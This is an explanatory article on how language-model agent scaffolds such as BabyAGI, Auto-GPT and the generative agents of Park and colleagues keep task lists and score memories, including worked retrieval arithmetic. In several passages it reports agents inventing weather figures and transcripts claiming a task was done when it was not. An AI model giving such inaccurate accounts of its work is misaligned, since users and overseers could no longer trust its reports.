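# Explicit task lists and importance scoring in language-model agents

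## What task lists and importance scores do in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to do a job with many steps, such as repairing a piece of software or compiling a market survey. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions that the model's text calls for, and stores whatever has to outlast a single exchange. Since 2023, programmers have often added task lists and importance scores to that software to keep long jobs in order. A task list is a written record of the work to be done, which changes as the job goes on. An importance score is a number for how much a stored memory matters. The language model usually assigns the score when the software stores the memory, and the software later uses it to help choose which memories to show the model again.

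Task lists and importance scores have both outlasted the programs that made them popular. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) lists a plan-updating tool among the built-in tools of Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), which surveys agent-memory systems, reports that most retrieval-based memories still follow a 2023 scoring scheme in which importance is one of three factors.

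### The agent loop

A language model takes in a text prompt, produces a text reply, and then stops. It processes both as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and generates the reply one token at a time. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the model on its own as having "no memory between calls, and no loop".

Suppose a radio station wants 150 words on tomorrow's weather in Leeds. A language model on its own will write them, but it has no access to the forecast, so it will guess the weather. To get a report based on the forecast, the station needs a scaffold, the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and stores its state. The scaffold writes a prompt containing the station's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool, including a forecast service. The model replies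 with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the forecast service and gives the coordinates of Leeds. The scaffold queries the service, adds the result (rain from noon, gusts of 50 miles an hour) to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The model replies with a second tool call, for any official wind warnings, and the scaffold fetches those too. The third reply contains the 150 words and no tool call, so the scaffold stops.

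That cycle is called the agent loop. The Leeds report needs only three calls, but Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user. Nearly all the difficulties with task lists and memories come from jobs of that length.

Builders do not agree on what to call the software around the model. Hugging Face separates the scaffold (the instructions, tool descriptions and remembered text the model works from) from the harness, which calls the model and decides when to stop, but notes that usage has not settled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broader, combined sense suits task lists and memory stores better because they belong to both layers. A scaffold in this sense has to store them and put some of their contents into the prompt.

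### Why builders kept state outside the model

A language model has no memory, but a chatbot can refer back to what the user wrote earlier because its software resends the whole conversation with every new message. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Conversation state*, describes each request as "independent and stateless" and tells them to supply the earlier messages themselves. Simon Willison, a software developer, has heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT in the hope of training a better bot. He says they wasted their time, since every new chat starts from nothing. Codex still resends the conversation each time, and Bolin acknowledges that the total text it transmits therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length.

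Resending works until the conversation outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can read at one time. The window has to hold both the prompt and the reply. In the spring of 2023, Pike (2023) reported in *32K of Context in Your Pocket* that developers had been working with limits of about 4,000 tokens, that the new GPT-4 doubled this, and that OpenAI was starting trials of a version with 32,000. OpenAI's model page for *GPT-4* lists the exact limit as 8,192 tokens. Anthropic's help page, *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so GPT-4's window held about 20 pages. A table of hourly temperatures in Leeds for one year has 8,760 rows and would not have fitted.

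Text that fit in the prompt still cost money. At OpenAI's listed price of $30 per million input tokens, a prompt of 8,000 tokens costs about 24 cents, so a loop of a hundred such calls costs about $24. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, warned that agents in continuous loops could quickly run up substantial bills.

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town of 25 characters, each with a written record of everything it had observed, planned or concluded. They reported that the full record did not fit into the window and could also distract the model, which is a reason to select memories even when space and price are not a concern. One character, Isabella, runs a café. When they summarized all her experiences and asked what she was passionate about, the answer was a bland list of collaborations, events and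 cleanliness. When the scaffold instead selected the stored memories relevant to the question, the answer mentioned making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party.

Space is much less scarce now. Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of a million tokens, about 120 times that of the original GPT-4, and Anthropic's software automatically summarises earlier messages when a conversation nears the limit. Distraction is still a problem. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* says that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as "context rot". Scaffold designers in 2026 therefore still have reason to select what the model reads, but they need a new justification for any technique that was justified in 2023 by the size of the window.

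### The spring of 2023

The best-known early programs of this kind appeared within two weeks of one another. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, shared his Task-Driven Autonomous Agent on Twitter on 28 March 2023, the date given in the README file of GitHub's *babyagi*. He then published a shorter version, BabyAGI. A friend made up that name, and Nakajima did not mean to imply that he had built an artificial general intelligence. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March, according to Kahn. The program was probably a little older, since Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* dates a first version, under another name, to 16 March, and Richards's announcement of 30 March, reproduced in DirectIndustry (2023), calls the program the "latest demo". Park and colleagues posted their paper on 7 April.

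### Two choices, one scarce resource

Once a scaffold stores more than the model can read, it needs a way to choose what the model sees. BabyAGI mainly chooses which task comes next. Nakajima based the design on his own habits. He told Fast Company Middle East that he does the first thing on his list in the morning, adds to the list during the day, and reorders it at night. BabyAGI follows the same routine, with a language model doing the tasks, adding new ones and reordering the list. The generative agents of Park and colleagues also make plans, but their best-known mechanism chooses which memories enter the prompt. For each situation, a retrieval function selects stored memories by recency (how recently the agent used a memory), importance, and relevance (how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation).

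Both questions arise for the radio station's agent if it works there for a few months. Its task list for today might be to fetch the forecast, check for wind warnings, look up the record rainfall for the date, write the report, and send it by six. Its store might hold four hundred notes from earlier days, while the scaffold might have room for only ten. One note is that the editor wants temperatures in Celsius, and another is that the forecast service returns the previous day's figures before five in the morning.

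Both choices determine how the agent uses the model's next call and the limited text the model can read on that call. A call used for the rainfall record is not available for the wind warning, and a note about the editor's taste takes up room that another note could use. The choices also affect each other, because the current task largely determines which notes count as relevant, and the notes included in the prompt influence which new tasks the model adds to the list.

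But they differ in timing, which affects how far to trust the numbers. BabyAGI reorders its list after each task, using the latest result. The generative agents fix a memory's importance when they store it, before anyone knows what questions will come up. Anthropic describes the same difficulty in current agents, where the model has to decide "what's worth remembering before it knows what's next". For example, a note about stale figures from the forecast service looks trivial when the agent writes it, but becomes the most useful note in the store the first time the agent starts work at 4:30 in the morning.

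### Embeddings and similarity of meaning

Relevance does not have this problem, because the scaffold computes it afresh for each question. It does so with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them, that a model computes from a piece of text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way, whatever their lengths:

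$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the arrows. A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

The similarity is easy to calculate by hand with invented embeddings of two numbers each. Suppose the question "Will listeners need umbrellas?" has the embedding (3, 4), the note "Heavy rain flooded Kirkstall Road" has (4, 3), and the note "The invoice is due on Friday" has (−4, 3). Each vector has length 5, so the question's similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 to the flood note and (−12 + 12)/25 = 0 to the invoice note. The question and the flood note share no words, so a search for matching words would have missed the connection.

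Closeness of meaning is still a poor guide to usefulness. A note that a listener once asked about umbrellas would score very high on this question but be useless. The warning about stale figures might score low, though the whole report depends on it. Builders add an importance score to catch notes like that warning. Whether a language model's guess at importance does catch them has to be tested by experiment.

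### Looping, goal drift and priority failure

Looping means repeating the same or equivalent steps without progress. Suppose the radio agent fetches the forecast and crosses the task off, and the model then adds "research tomorrow's weather in Leeds" to the list. The agent fetches the same forecast again, and the model adds "gather weather data for the report". Because the entries are worded differently, a scaffold that checks only for exact duplicates will let this continue until the money runs out. Repetition is not always looping, since an agent may query the service every ten minutes while it waits for new figures due at five.

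Goal drift occurs when an agent moves away from the user's goal over time. Suppose an editor asks an agent for a weather report. The forecast mentions strong gusts, so the agent looks up past gales in Yorkshire. One of the gales damaged a church, so it looks up the church. By six o'clock it has a long draft on the county's storms and no weather report. Each step followed reasonably from the one before, so a reader who checks the steps one at a time may find nothing wrong. The same steps would not be drift if the editor had telephoned at four to ask for a piece on gales.

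A priority failure occurs when the agent does or retrieves a less useful item while a more useful one waits. For example, at ten to six the radio agent is looking up the record rainfall for the date, while "check for wind warnings" is two lines further down the list. The agent is making progress and has kept to its goal, but it is doing the tasks in the wrong order, and the report goes out without the warning. Priority failures in memory retrieval are harder to spot, because a transcript of only what the model read and wrote doesn't show the note that the scaffold left in the store. Counting priority failures also requires a measure of usefulness other than the agent's own ranking, because by that ranking the agent always did the most useful item first.

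### What different kinds of evidence can show

Published code shows what a scaffold does on each cycle, such as whether a priority is a number or a position in a list, and what happens when the list is empty. Readers can also use it to correct loose reporting. Kahn describes people using BabyAGI to run a sales operation, but also mentions that Nakajima's original version did not carry out its own proposals; other developers added that ability. The code cannot show whether a model orders the tasks well, because that depends on the model's replies.

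Programmers wrote systems with numerical priorities and limits on attention long before language models existed. Those systems help distinguish problems common to any agenda from those that arise when a language model maintains it. They are a weak guide to how often a current agent will fail, because people wrote their possible actions by hand, as Park and colleagues note of older cognitive architectures.

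The best evidence of cause and effect comes from ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed. Park and colleagues interviewed their simulated characters with memory, reflection (drawing general conclusions from memories) and planning in place, and again with limited access to them, and found that each component made the characters more believable. Believability is the right measure for a simulated town, but a coding agent has to produce a working program. Removing a whole component also does not isolate the effect of the importance score inside it. Results also vary by chance. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on 75 per cent of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. One good run with a task list and one bad run without it are therefore very weak evidence that the list helped. Anthropic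 also stresses that a test of an agent evaluates the model and scaffold together, so a result for one pairing may not hold when either changes.

Records of real runs show that a failure happens and what led up to it. Experiments that report a single final score often hide both. The records seldom show how common the failure is, because people publish the runs that amused or alarmed them. A transcript can also be wrong about what happened in its own run. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message says the flight is booked, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the radio agent could write "report sent" without having sent one.

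Developers who keep or drop a task list or importance score have usually watched it work at a scale that no academic experiment reaches, but their reasons are mixed and include price, speed, users' liking for a visible checklist, and a better model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions go stale. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish jobs too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the scaffold. They had to revisit those resets when they put Claude Opus 4.5 into the same scaffold. A company's decision to withdraw a task list is therefore evidence about the model it has just released, and the list may well have helped the previous model.

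## How BabyAGI and Auto-GPT store and order their work

The April 2023 version of BabyAGI has 140 lines by Nakajima's count on GitHub, of which 105 are code and the rest comments and blanks. He has since moved it to an archive on GitHub, and the name now belongs to a framework for storing and running functions, available from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The 2023 design is easiest to study in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*. LangChain rebuilt the script from its library of ready-made parts for language-model programs, and the guide includes both the code and the output of a real run.

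### One pass through the loop

The user supplies an objective and, optionally, a first task. Without one, LangChain's version starts from "Make a todo list". It then repeats five steps:

1. The scaffold takes the first task off the front of the list.
2. It sends the model an execution prompt and treats the reply as the task's result.
3. It saves the result, with the task's name attached, in a store that it can search by embedding.
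4. It sends the model a creation prompt and adds each line of the reply to the end of the list as a new task.
5. It sends the model a reordering prompt and replaces the whole list with the reply.

One pass takes three calls to the model, and two of the three go on managing the list.

The execution prompt consists of a sentence describing the model as an AI that performs one task for the objective, the names of up to five finished tasks to take into account, and the task itself. In this version the model has no tools, so executing a task means writing text about it. LangChain says the agent can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

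The creation prompt contains the objective, the latest result, the task that produced it and the names of the tasks still waiting. It ends with a request for new tasks that do not overlap with the waiting ones. The reordering prompt contains only the objective and the names of the waiting tasks, including the new ones. The model must clean up their formatting, reprioritize them and return them as a numbered list. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks."

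The cleaning is probably there because the creation prompt specifies an array, but the code turns each line into a task. A model may well write the array on a single line, in which case five tasks would enter the list as one, and only the reordering call could separate them.

### Priority as a position in a list

BabyAGI stores a name and an identifying number for each task, but no priority. The scaffold always takes the first task on the list, so the order of the list is the only ranking. VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*, a teaching page, describes the script as having a "priority queue". Programmers use that term for a structure that stores a value with each item and always returns the item with the best value, much as AM, a mathematical discovery program of the 1970s, did with its agenda. BabyAGI has a plain queue, which the model rewrites after every task. The list doesn't show how much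 one task outranks another or why, either to a reader or to the model when it next reorders the tasks.

LangChain's prompt also leaves the meaning of priority to the model. *BabyAGI源码解读(2)*, a Chinese commentary on the source code, reproduces a later version of Nakajima's script in which the model is instructed to rank a task higher if other tasks depend on it or if it is more necessary for the objective. This definition is sensible, but a prerequisite and an essential task can be different tasks, and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them.

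Nakajima's README says BabyAGI reorders tasks based on the objective and the result of the previous task, but the code does not include the result in the reordering prompt. The result can affect the order only through the names of the new tasks that the model has just created from it. Suppose the radio station's agent in Leeds fetches a forecast with gusts of 70 miles an hour. If the model does not create a task about the gusts, the reordering prompt gives it no new reason to move "check for wind warnings" up the list.

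The model can also drop tasks when it retypes the list. LangChain's JavaScript guide to BabyAGI includes a run with the objective "Write a weather report for SF today" in which ten tasks were waiting after the second task was taken off the list. Only two of the ten appear in the next list. The eight missing tasks include the check for weather alerts and warnings, and the new list has checks of the UV index, dew point and barometric pressure instead. The creation step can only add tasks, so the reordering step must have dropped them, despite the instruction not to remove any.

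The model may have left the eight out, but the scaffold can also lose tasks. In LangChain's packaged Python code, the parser splits each line of the reordered list at its first full stop and discards any line that has none. It keeps "3. Check the wind speed" but drops "3) Check the wind speed" without an error message. A longer run in the JavaScript guide may also have lost tasks to a length limit on the model's replies. Three successive lists break off in the middle of a phrase, one of them at "Compare the forecast", and any tasks after that point would have been lost.

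Other programmers noticed some of these problems. A port on GitHub uses the model's reply only to sort the existing list, so a task the model omits moves to the end of the list instead of being lost. A task the model rewords also moves to the end, because the code looks for an exact match, but that is a much smaller loss. A modified copy on Hugging Face adds the line "Do not make up any tasks" to the reordering prompt, presumably because the model had done so. The later official script keeps the existing list if the reordering reply is empty, but a reply with even one usable line replaces the whole list.

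### Results that later tasks never see

Before each task, the scaffold searches its store for the five most relevant results, always using the objective as the query. It then gives the model only the names of the tasks that produced those results. The prompt for writing the weather report may therefore list "Gather data on the expected temperature range for the day" as a finished task, but it will not include a temperature. A result is included in only one later prompt, the creation prompt that immediately follows it.

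The programmer hskimim (2023), who went through the official script in a Korean blog post that May, pointed out both the fixed query and the missing results. hskimim interprets the fixed query as a way to keep the work consistent with what the user wanted. The objective is already in every prompt, though, so the query does little more to ensure this. Because the query never changes, the same five early results that closely resemble the objective can be retrieved for the whole run, while the names of most other finished tasks are never retrieved.

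The creation prompt also doesn't include a list of finished tasks. The model is instructed not to duplicate waiting tasks but has almost no information about what it has already done, which is one obvious way the loops that users of these programs reported could arise. In the longer JavaScript run, the fifth and tenth tasks were both to research San Francisco's average wind speed over the past month, in identical words. The first answer was 3.2 metres per second and the second was 2.7.

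The script that hskimim reproduces has another fault, which the post does not mention. The scaffold stores each result under its task's number, but the reordering prompt in that version requires the model to number the list from 1 every time, so the next task to run is always number 1. If the model follows the prompt, each result overwrites the previous one, and the store never holds more than one entry. LangChain's version avoids this by continuing the numbering from the task just finished.

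### A weather report for San Francisco

The run in LangChain's Python guide has the same objective, "Write a weather report for SF today". The first task, "Make a todo list", produces four sensible lines that end with publishing the report. From these the model creates a list of five tasks:

1. Gather data on the expected temperature range.
2. Collect data on the expected precipitation.
3. Analyze the data and create a weather report.
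4. Check the current weather conditions.
5. Publish the weather report.

The order is slightly wrong, since the agent would write the report before checking the current weather. The next reordering corrects that.

For the temperature task, the model replies that it has gathered the data and that the forecast is 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, although it had no access to a forecast. It then adds five tasks, bringing the list to nine: calculate the average temperature, determine the probability of precipitation, identify warnings, research historical weather patterns and compare the expected range with the historical average. All five go ahead of writing the report, which moves from third place to eighth. "Publish the weather report" correctly stays last.

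The third task is to check current conditions. The model outputs a temperature of 65 degrees and an expected range of 60 to 70, which contradicts the range it gave one step earlier. The contradiction arises because the code lets the third execution prompt include the name of the temperature task but not the numbers. The run then ends before the agent writes the report, because the guide limits it to three steps. According to a comment beside that setting, the program "will keep on going forever" without a limit.

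LangChain's companion guide, *BabyAGI with Tools*, lets the model search the web. LangChain says it made the change because the earlier execution step "was just an LLM which made stuff up". The search results show that the run took place on 9 April 2023, and its weather data is real. The tasks are in a worse order than before, with "Research current weather conditions in San Francisco" coming after "Submit the report" in the first full list. The second task then produces two sentences that could serve as a short weather report, giving 67 degrees, west-north-westerly winds at 10 to 15 miles an hour, and clear to partly cloudy skies.

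A person would have stopped there, but BabyAGI has no step that compares a result with the objective. The scaffold stored the two sentences as the result of a data-gathering task and prompted the model for more tasks. The list grew to 18 tasks, seven of which begin "Include any relevant data from" and differ only in the source, from nearby cities to satellite images. For the third task, researching current conditions, the agent ran practically the same search for the third time.

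The ten-step JavaScript run, which also had a search tool, shows the same thing at greater length. The objective was a short weather report for today, and the first task produced one. Nine more tasks followed, about the coming days, the past week and the past month. Two of them were to create graphs, though the agent had no tool for drawing them. The result of one was only the task's name without the word "Create", and the scaffold stored it like any other result.

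These demonstrations, which LangChain ran on models from early 2023, cannot show how often BabyAGI failed. But BabyAGI's code has no test for whether the objective has been met, and a better model would not have changed that.

### How fast the list grows

The growth of the list follows from simple arithmetic, though neither Nakajima nor LangChain sets it out. The list starts with one task. Each step removes one task and, suppose, adds *b* new ones. The number waiting after *n* steps is then

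$$L_n = L_{n-1} - 1 + b, \qquad L_0 = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_n = 1 + (b-1)\,n.$$

In the Python guide's first run, *b* is 5 both times, which gives the observed lists of 5 and 9 tasks. The scaffold also made a list after the third task, which would have had 13 tasks at the same rate, but it stopped before printing it. After 100 steps, the agent would have done 100 of the 501 tasks it had created, leaving 401 waiting. In the long run it does one task in every *b*, here a fifth of them, and the order of the list determines which ones.

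If *b* is exactly 1, the list stays at one task forever. For the list to empty, the agent must add fewer than one task per step on average, and it must then clear any backlog. Ten steps that each add five tasks leave 41 waiting, so the agent would need 41 more steps even if the model proposed nothing else.

Treating *b* as constant is a simplification. hskimim expected the number of new tasks to fall as the run went on, because new tasks must not overlap with those already waiting, but thought this would take so many passes that the user should set a limit. The four published runs provide some support for the expected fall.

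| LangChain's run | Tasks on the list at the start of each step |
|---|---|
| Python, no tools | 1, 5, 9 |
| Python, with search | 1, 9, 18 |
| JavaScript, no tools | 1, 11, 11 |
| JavaScript, with search | 1, 8, 12, 12, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 6 |

In the last run, the list shrinks from the sixth step onwards. The model may have run out of new tasks to propose, or the reordering step may have dropped tasks as fast as they arrived. The printout shows only the finished list, so either is possible. The other JavaScript run lost tasks, so a shorter list isn't necessarily a sign of progress.

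In LangChain's Python code, it is very hard for *b* to reach zero because every non-blank line of the creation reply becomes a task. If the model answers "No further tasks are needed", that sentence joins the list. The list can empty only if the reply is blank or the reordering step loses tasks. Even then, the loop keeps running without doing anything until it reaches the step limit, or forever if there is none. The later official script handles both cases better, since the model may reply that there are no tasks to add, and the program prints "Done." and stops once the list is empty. An empty list still means only that the model has no more suggestions, so the program could stop without having written the report.

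### Auto-GPT's goals and plan

Auto-GPT has no such list. When the program starts, the user enters a name for the agent, a role and up to five goals. According to Hugging Face's copy of the set-up code, a user who just presses Enter gets "Entrepreneur-GPT", with the goals of increasing net worth, growing a Twitter account, and developing and managing multiple businesses. Auto-GPT could also write the goals itself from a brief description, as Packt's *Rock solid prompt* notes. Either way, the scaffold puts the goals into the fixed opening of every prompt, and nothing in the loop rewrites them. A long run therefore cannot push them out of the context window, as it might if they appeared only in the first message. But "increase net worth" has no natural end, so repeating it in every prompt does not help the model decide when to stop.

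The original prompt file, which a user copied to the code-sharing site Val Town, also requires each reply to contain a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan in a short bulleted list, a criticism and a summary to speak aloud, followed by one command such as a web search or writing a file. The criticism is part of a broader instruction to self-assess, which includes the line "Constructively self-criticize your big-picture behavior constantly." The prompt also states that every command has a cost and that the model should aim for the fewest steps.

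The plan is the nearest thing in Auto-GPT to a task list, but the scaffold does not use it to choose tasks. In the copy of the main loop on Hugging Face, the code prints the model's thoughts for the user and then carries out the command. The agent object stores a message history, a memory and the goals, but no queue. Every prompt ends with the same request to determine the next command because, according to a comment in the code, the memories and earlier messages before it can distract the model from choosing the next task. Auto-GPT therefore chooses its next task afresh at every step, and the old plan is available only in the text of earlier replies.

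A plan can still last for some time because the model copies it from one response to the next. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a developer who posts as stevenic ran the prompt through GPT-4 by hand with the goal "write a short story about flowers". The first plan had seven items, beginning with research into the meanings of flowers. After receiving the search results, the model dropped that item and repeated the other six word for word. Later it split "Choose the best one and outline the plot" into two items. The plan also included a cover picture and a tweet, which the goal doesn't mention, and both stayed in every later version. The developer was not convinced that the criticism field was needed, but found that removing the reasoning field caused problems.

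Auto-GPT also retrieves memories differently from BabyAGI. In Hugging Face's *AutoGPT / autogpt /chat.py*, another copied file, the query is the last nine messages of the conversation, so it changes as the work proceeds. The scaffold fetches up to ten memories, each with the model's earlier reply and the full result of the command. It drops memories from the end of the list until this part of the prompt is down to 2,500 tokens, then fills the remaining space with recent messages, newest first. The prompt therefore usually includes the temperature the agent has just looked up.

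LangChain also rebuilt Auto-GPT and gave it the weather report task. In the run of 18 April 2023 recorded in LangChain's *AutoGPT*, the agent searched for the current weather, wrote a report to a file and issued the "finish" command. It called the model three times. Three passes of BabyAGI take at least nine calls, and in LangChain's run they had produced no file. Auto-GPT's plan shrank from two items to one, and then to the intention to finish. The comparison is only suggestive, because LangChain used a chat model for this run and a different type of OpenAI model for BabyAGI, and published a single run of each.

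The search result gave only 54 degrees, sunshine and some text about which temperatures most people find ideal, but the agent's report added a high of 62, a low of 50 and no chance of rain. In the same reply, the criticism field reads "I need to make sure that the weather report is accurate and informative." The model wrote this reminder together with the made-up figures, and no later step checked one against the other. The model also decides when to stop. In LangChain's code for the loop, the program ends as soon as the model issues "finish", whether or not it has met the goals. Auto-GPT can therefore stop when the work is done, which the first BabyAGI could not, but it can also stop too soon. Unless the user switches on continuous mode, the original program waits for permission before each command, so the user could catch some of these mistakes.

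### Later descriptions of Auto-GPT

Some later accounts attribute BabyAGI's components to Auto-GPT. *What is AutoGPT?*, Belcic's explainer for IBM, describes a "task creation agent" that breaks the goal into a sequence of tasks and a "task prioritization agent" that checks whether they can be done in that order. Auto-GPT's 2023 code contains neither. Its model could issue commands to start helper agents, but no permanent component created or ranked tasks, and the program stored no task list. Belcic's workflow describes BabyAGI's three prompts fairly well.

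The mix-up may date from the first weeks, when people used the names loosely. Kahn's April 2023 article in Fortune calls BabyAGI one popular version of "AutoGPT", which it treats as a category of software. The difference matters when reading reports of failure because, of the two, only BabyAGI can fail when a reordering step drops a task or moves it too far down the list. If Auto-GPT does the wrong thing next, the cause must be what the model read or the choice it made.

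### BabyCatAGI

Nakajima later wrote a series of variants, several with names in alphabetical order. AI Agent Store's *BabyBeeAGI* describes an early one that revised its task list as it ran. Its successor, BabyCatAGI, stopped revising the list. According to E2B's directory of agents, it has about 300 lines of code and creates its tasks once, then works through them and combines their results into a summary report.

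Tasks in BabyCatAGI can also list their dependencies, which are the earlier tasks whose results they need. The scaffold uses this list to fetch the results themselves, whereas BabyAGI relied on a similarity search that returned only task names. According to AI Agent Store's *BabyCatAGI*, a task may have several dependencies, and the program stores its outputs in an ordinary array. For the weather report, the writing task would depend on the tasks for temperature, rain and warnings, so the model would receive all three results.

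The change also stops the backlog from growing. With *b* at zero after the first step, a list of six tasks is finished after six more steps, provided that each one completes. However, nothing learned during the run can add a task. If the forecast for Leeds includes a gale and the original list had no check for warnings, BabyCatAGI will write its report without checking for them. Nakajima tried to compensate for this between runs in a later variant. E2B reports that this variant stores a reflection at the end of each run and retrieves the most relevant one to guide the next task list.

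## How generative agents score their memories

BabyAGI uses one criterion, similarity to the objective, to choose which finished tasks to mention to the model. The scaffold behind Park and colleagues' simulated town combines three criteria. For each character, it keeps a memory stream, which is a list of short sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". It stores each sentence with the times it was created and last retrieved. Before the model decides what a character will do or say, the scaffold scores every memory in that character's stream against the current situation. It then adds memories to the prompt, starting with the highest-scoring, until the prompt has no more room.

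### The formula

Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by half a per cent for every hour of game time since the scaffold last retrieved the memory. After *h* hours it is

$$\text{recency}=0.995^{\,h}.$$

A memory last retrieved a day ago has a recency of 0.89, and one last retrieved a week ago has 0.43.

When the scaffold creates a memory, it prompts the language model to rate the memory's "likely poignancy" as a whole number from 1 to 10, which becomes its importance score. The prompt defines 1 as "purely mundane", such as brushing teeth or making a bed, and 10 as "extremely poignant", such as a break-up or a college acceptance. ChatGPT, the model used for the town's agents, gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. The design has no step that revises the score later.

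Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory's embedding and the embedding of a query, such as a question another character has just asked.

If the scaffold added these three numbers as they stand, importance would dominate, because a single point of importance is worth more than the whole possible range of recency. The scaffold therefore applies min-max scaling to each component, which stretches its values across the stream so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

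$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

It then adds the scaled components, each multiplied by a weight α:

$$\text{score}=\alpha_{\text{recency}}\,\widehat{\text{recency}}+\alpha_{\text{importance}}\,\widehat{\text{importance}}+\alpha_{\text{relevance}}\,\widehat{\text{relevance}}$$

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, so a score can range from 0 to 3. In *Architecting Generative Agents*, a lecture at Stanford, Park (2024) gives the same formula but leaves the weights as symbols.

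It is less certain that the released code uses the paper's weights. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* reports that it does, with all three set to 1. But a program can multiply a component more than once, so reproducing the town exactly requires checking every multiplier in retrieve.py, which contains the retrieval function. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), an evaluation of memory in coding agents, uses different weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance, and describes its version as "an adaptation, not a replication".

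The paper also doesn't cover the case where every memory has the same importance, which makes the scaling formula divide zero by zero. In Mesa-LLM, a Python library for simulations, a comment in *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* describes the scaling function as mirroring the one in retrieve.py. That function gives every memory 0.5 when all the values are equal.

### Slow decay, stretched

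Park and colleagues do not work out the combined effect of the decay and the scaling, but the calculation is short. At a decay factor of 0.995 an hour, recency takes about 138 hours, or nearly six days, to halve. The town's full run covered only two days of game time, so a memory that the scaffold never retrieved would still have a recency of 0.79 at the end. Before scaling, then, recency differs little between old and new memories.

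Scaling turns that small difference into a large one. In a stream whose oldest memory is 48 hours old, that memory's score goes from 0.79 to 0 and the newest memory gets 1. A memory halfway between them in age gets 0.47, so scaled recency falls in almost a straight line from newest to oldest. With a decay factor of 0.99, the halfway memory would get 0.44. Over a run this short, the decay factor matters much less than the age of the oldest memory.

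The same gap in time can therefore change a memory's score by very different amounts. Two hours into a run, the newest memory scores a full point higher for recency than one from the start, which equals the difference in importance score between the most and least poignant things that have happened to the character. Two days into the run, a new memory scores only about 0.05 of a point higher for recency than one two hours old.

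Importance behaves the same way. If a character has had a dull morning and its memories' ratings range from 1 to 3, the memories rated 3 get a score of 1. After a break-up rated 10, those same memories get 0.22, although their stored ratings have not changed.

### A ranking reversed by a memory that is never chosen

Scaling depends on the whole memory stream, so one memory can change the order of two others. Suppose another character asks Isabella what is going on at her café, and the prompt has room for only one memory. She remembers setting out the pastries an hour ago and a friend agreeing, thirty hours ago, to help with her party. The figures in this table are invented, and each score adds recency, importance and relevance in that order.

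| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Score with two memories | Score with three memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastries | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| Party | 30 | 8 | 0.75 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.79 + 1 + 0.83 = 2.62 |
| Leaking roof | 200 | 5 | 0.50 | not in the stream | 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

With only two memories in the stream, scaling preserves which memory scores higher on each measure but not by how much. The pastries score higher on recency and similarity, and the party scores higher on importance. A lead of 0.05 in similarity therefore counts as much as a lead of six points in importance.

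If the agent also has a memory of a leaking roof from eight days ago, the party overtakes the pastries by 2.62 to 2. The roof memory is the oldest and least similar of the three, so it gets the zeros for recency and relevance that the party had before, and the party's values rise to 0.79 and 0.83. The roof memory scores 0.5 and doesn't reach the prompt, so a transcript would not include the memory that changed the answer.

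The ranking also reverses with the unequal weights from *Measure Before You Manage*. Before the roof enters the stream, the pastries score 3.5 and the party scores 2. Afterwards, the pastries still score 3.5, but the party scores 4.89.

In a stream of several hundred memories, one more entry seldom sets a new highest or lowest value, so a swing this large is most likely early in a run or when the scaffold scores only a short list. Deleting memories can also cause such a swing, and Mesa-LLM by default keeps only the latest 200 entries. In the café example, deleting the memory about the roof would make the one about the pastries rank first again, so a programmer cannot assume that deleting unused memories leaves the ranking of the others unchanged.

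Scoring on a fixed scale avoids the problem. *AURA* (2026), a design for agents that look for needs a user has not stated, divides importance by 10 and has no min-max step. Each memory's score then depends only on that memory and the query. If the scaffold divides importance by 10, leaves the other two components unchanged and weights all three equally, the party scores 2.41 and the pastries score 2.00, whether or not the roof is in the stream.

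The fixed scale brings back the imbalance that Park and colleagues were correcting. In a two-day run, recency can differ by at most 0.21 between two memories, while importance can differ by 0.9. A designer who wants recency to count would have to give it a larger weight or a faster decay, and choose that value based on the length of the run.

### Retrieval makes a memory recent again

Each time the scaffold retrieves a memory, that memory's recency resets, which makes it more likely to be retrieved again. Suppose two memories in a stream that spans two days are both 40 hours old and equally important and relevant, and the scaffold has room for only one. If a similar question comes up an hour later, the memory it retrieved will have a recency score 0.85 points higher than the other's. If importance ratings in the stream run from 1 to 10, the other memory would need a rating almost eight points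 higher to make up the difference.

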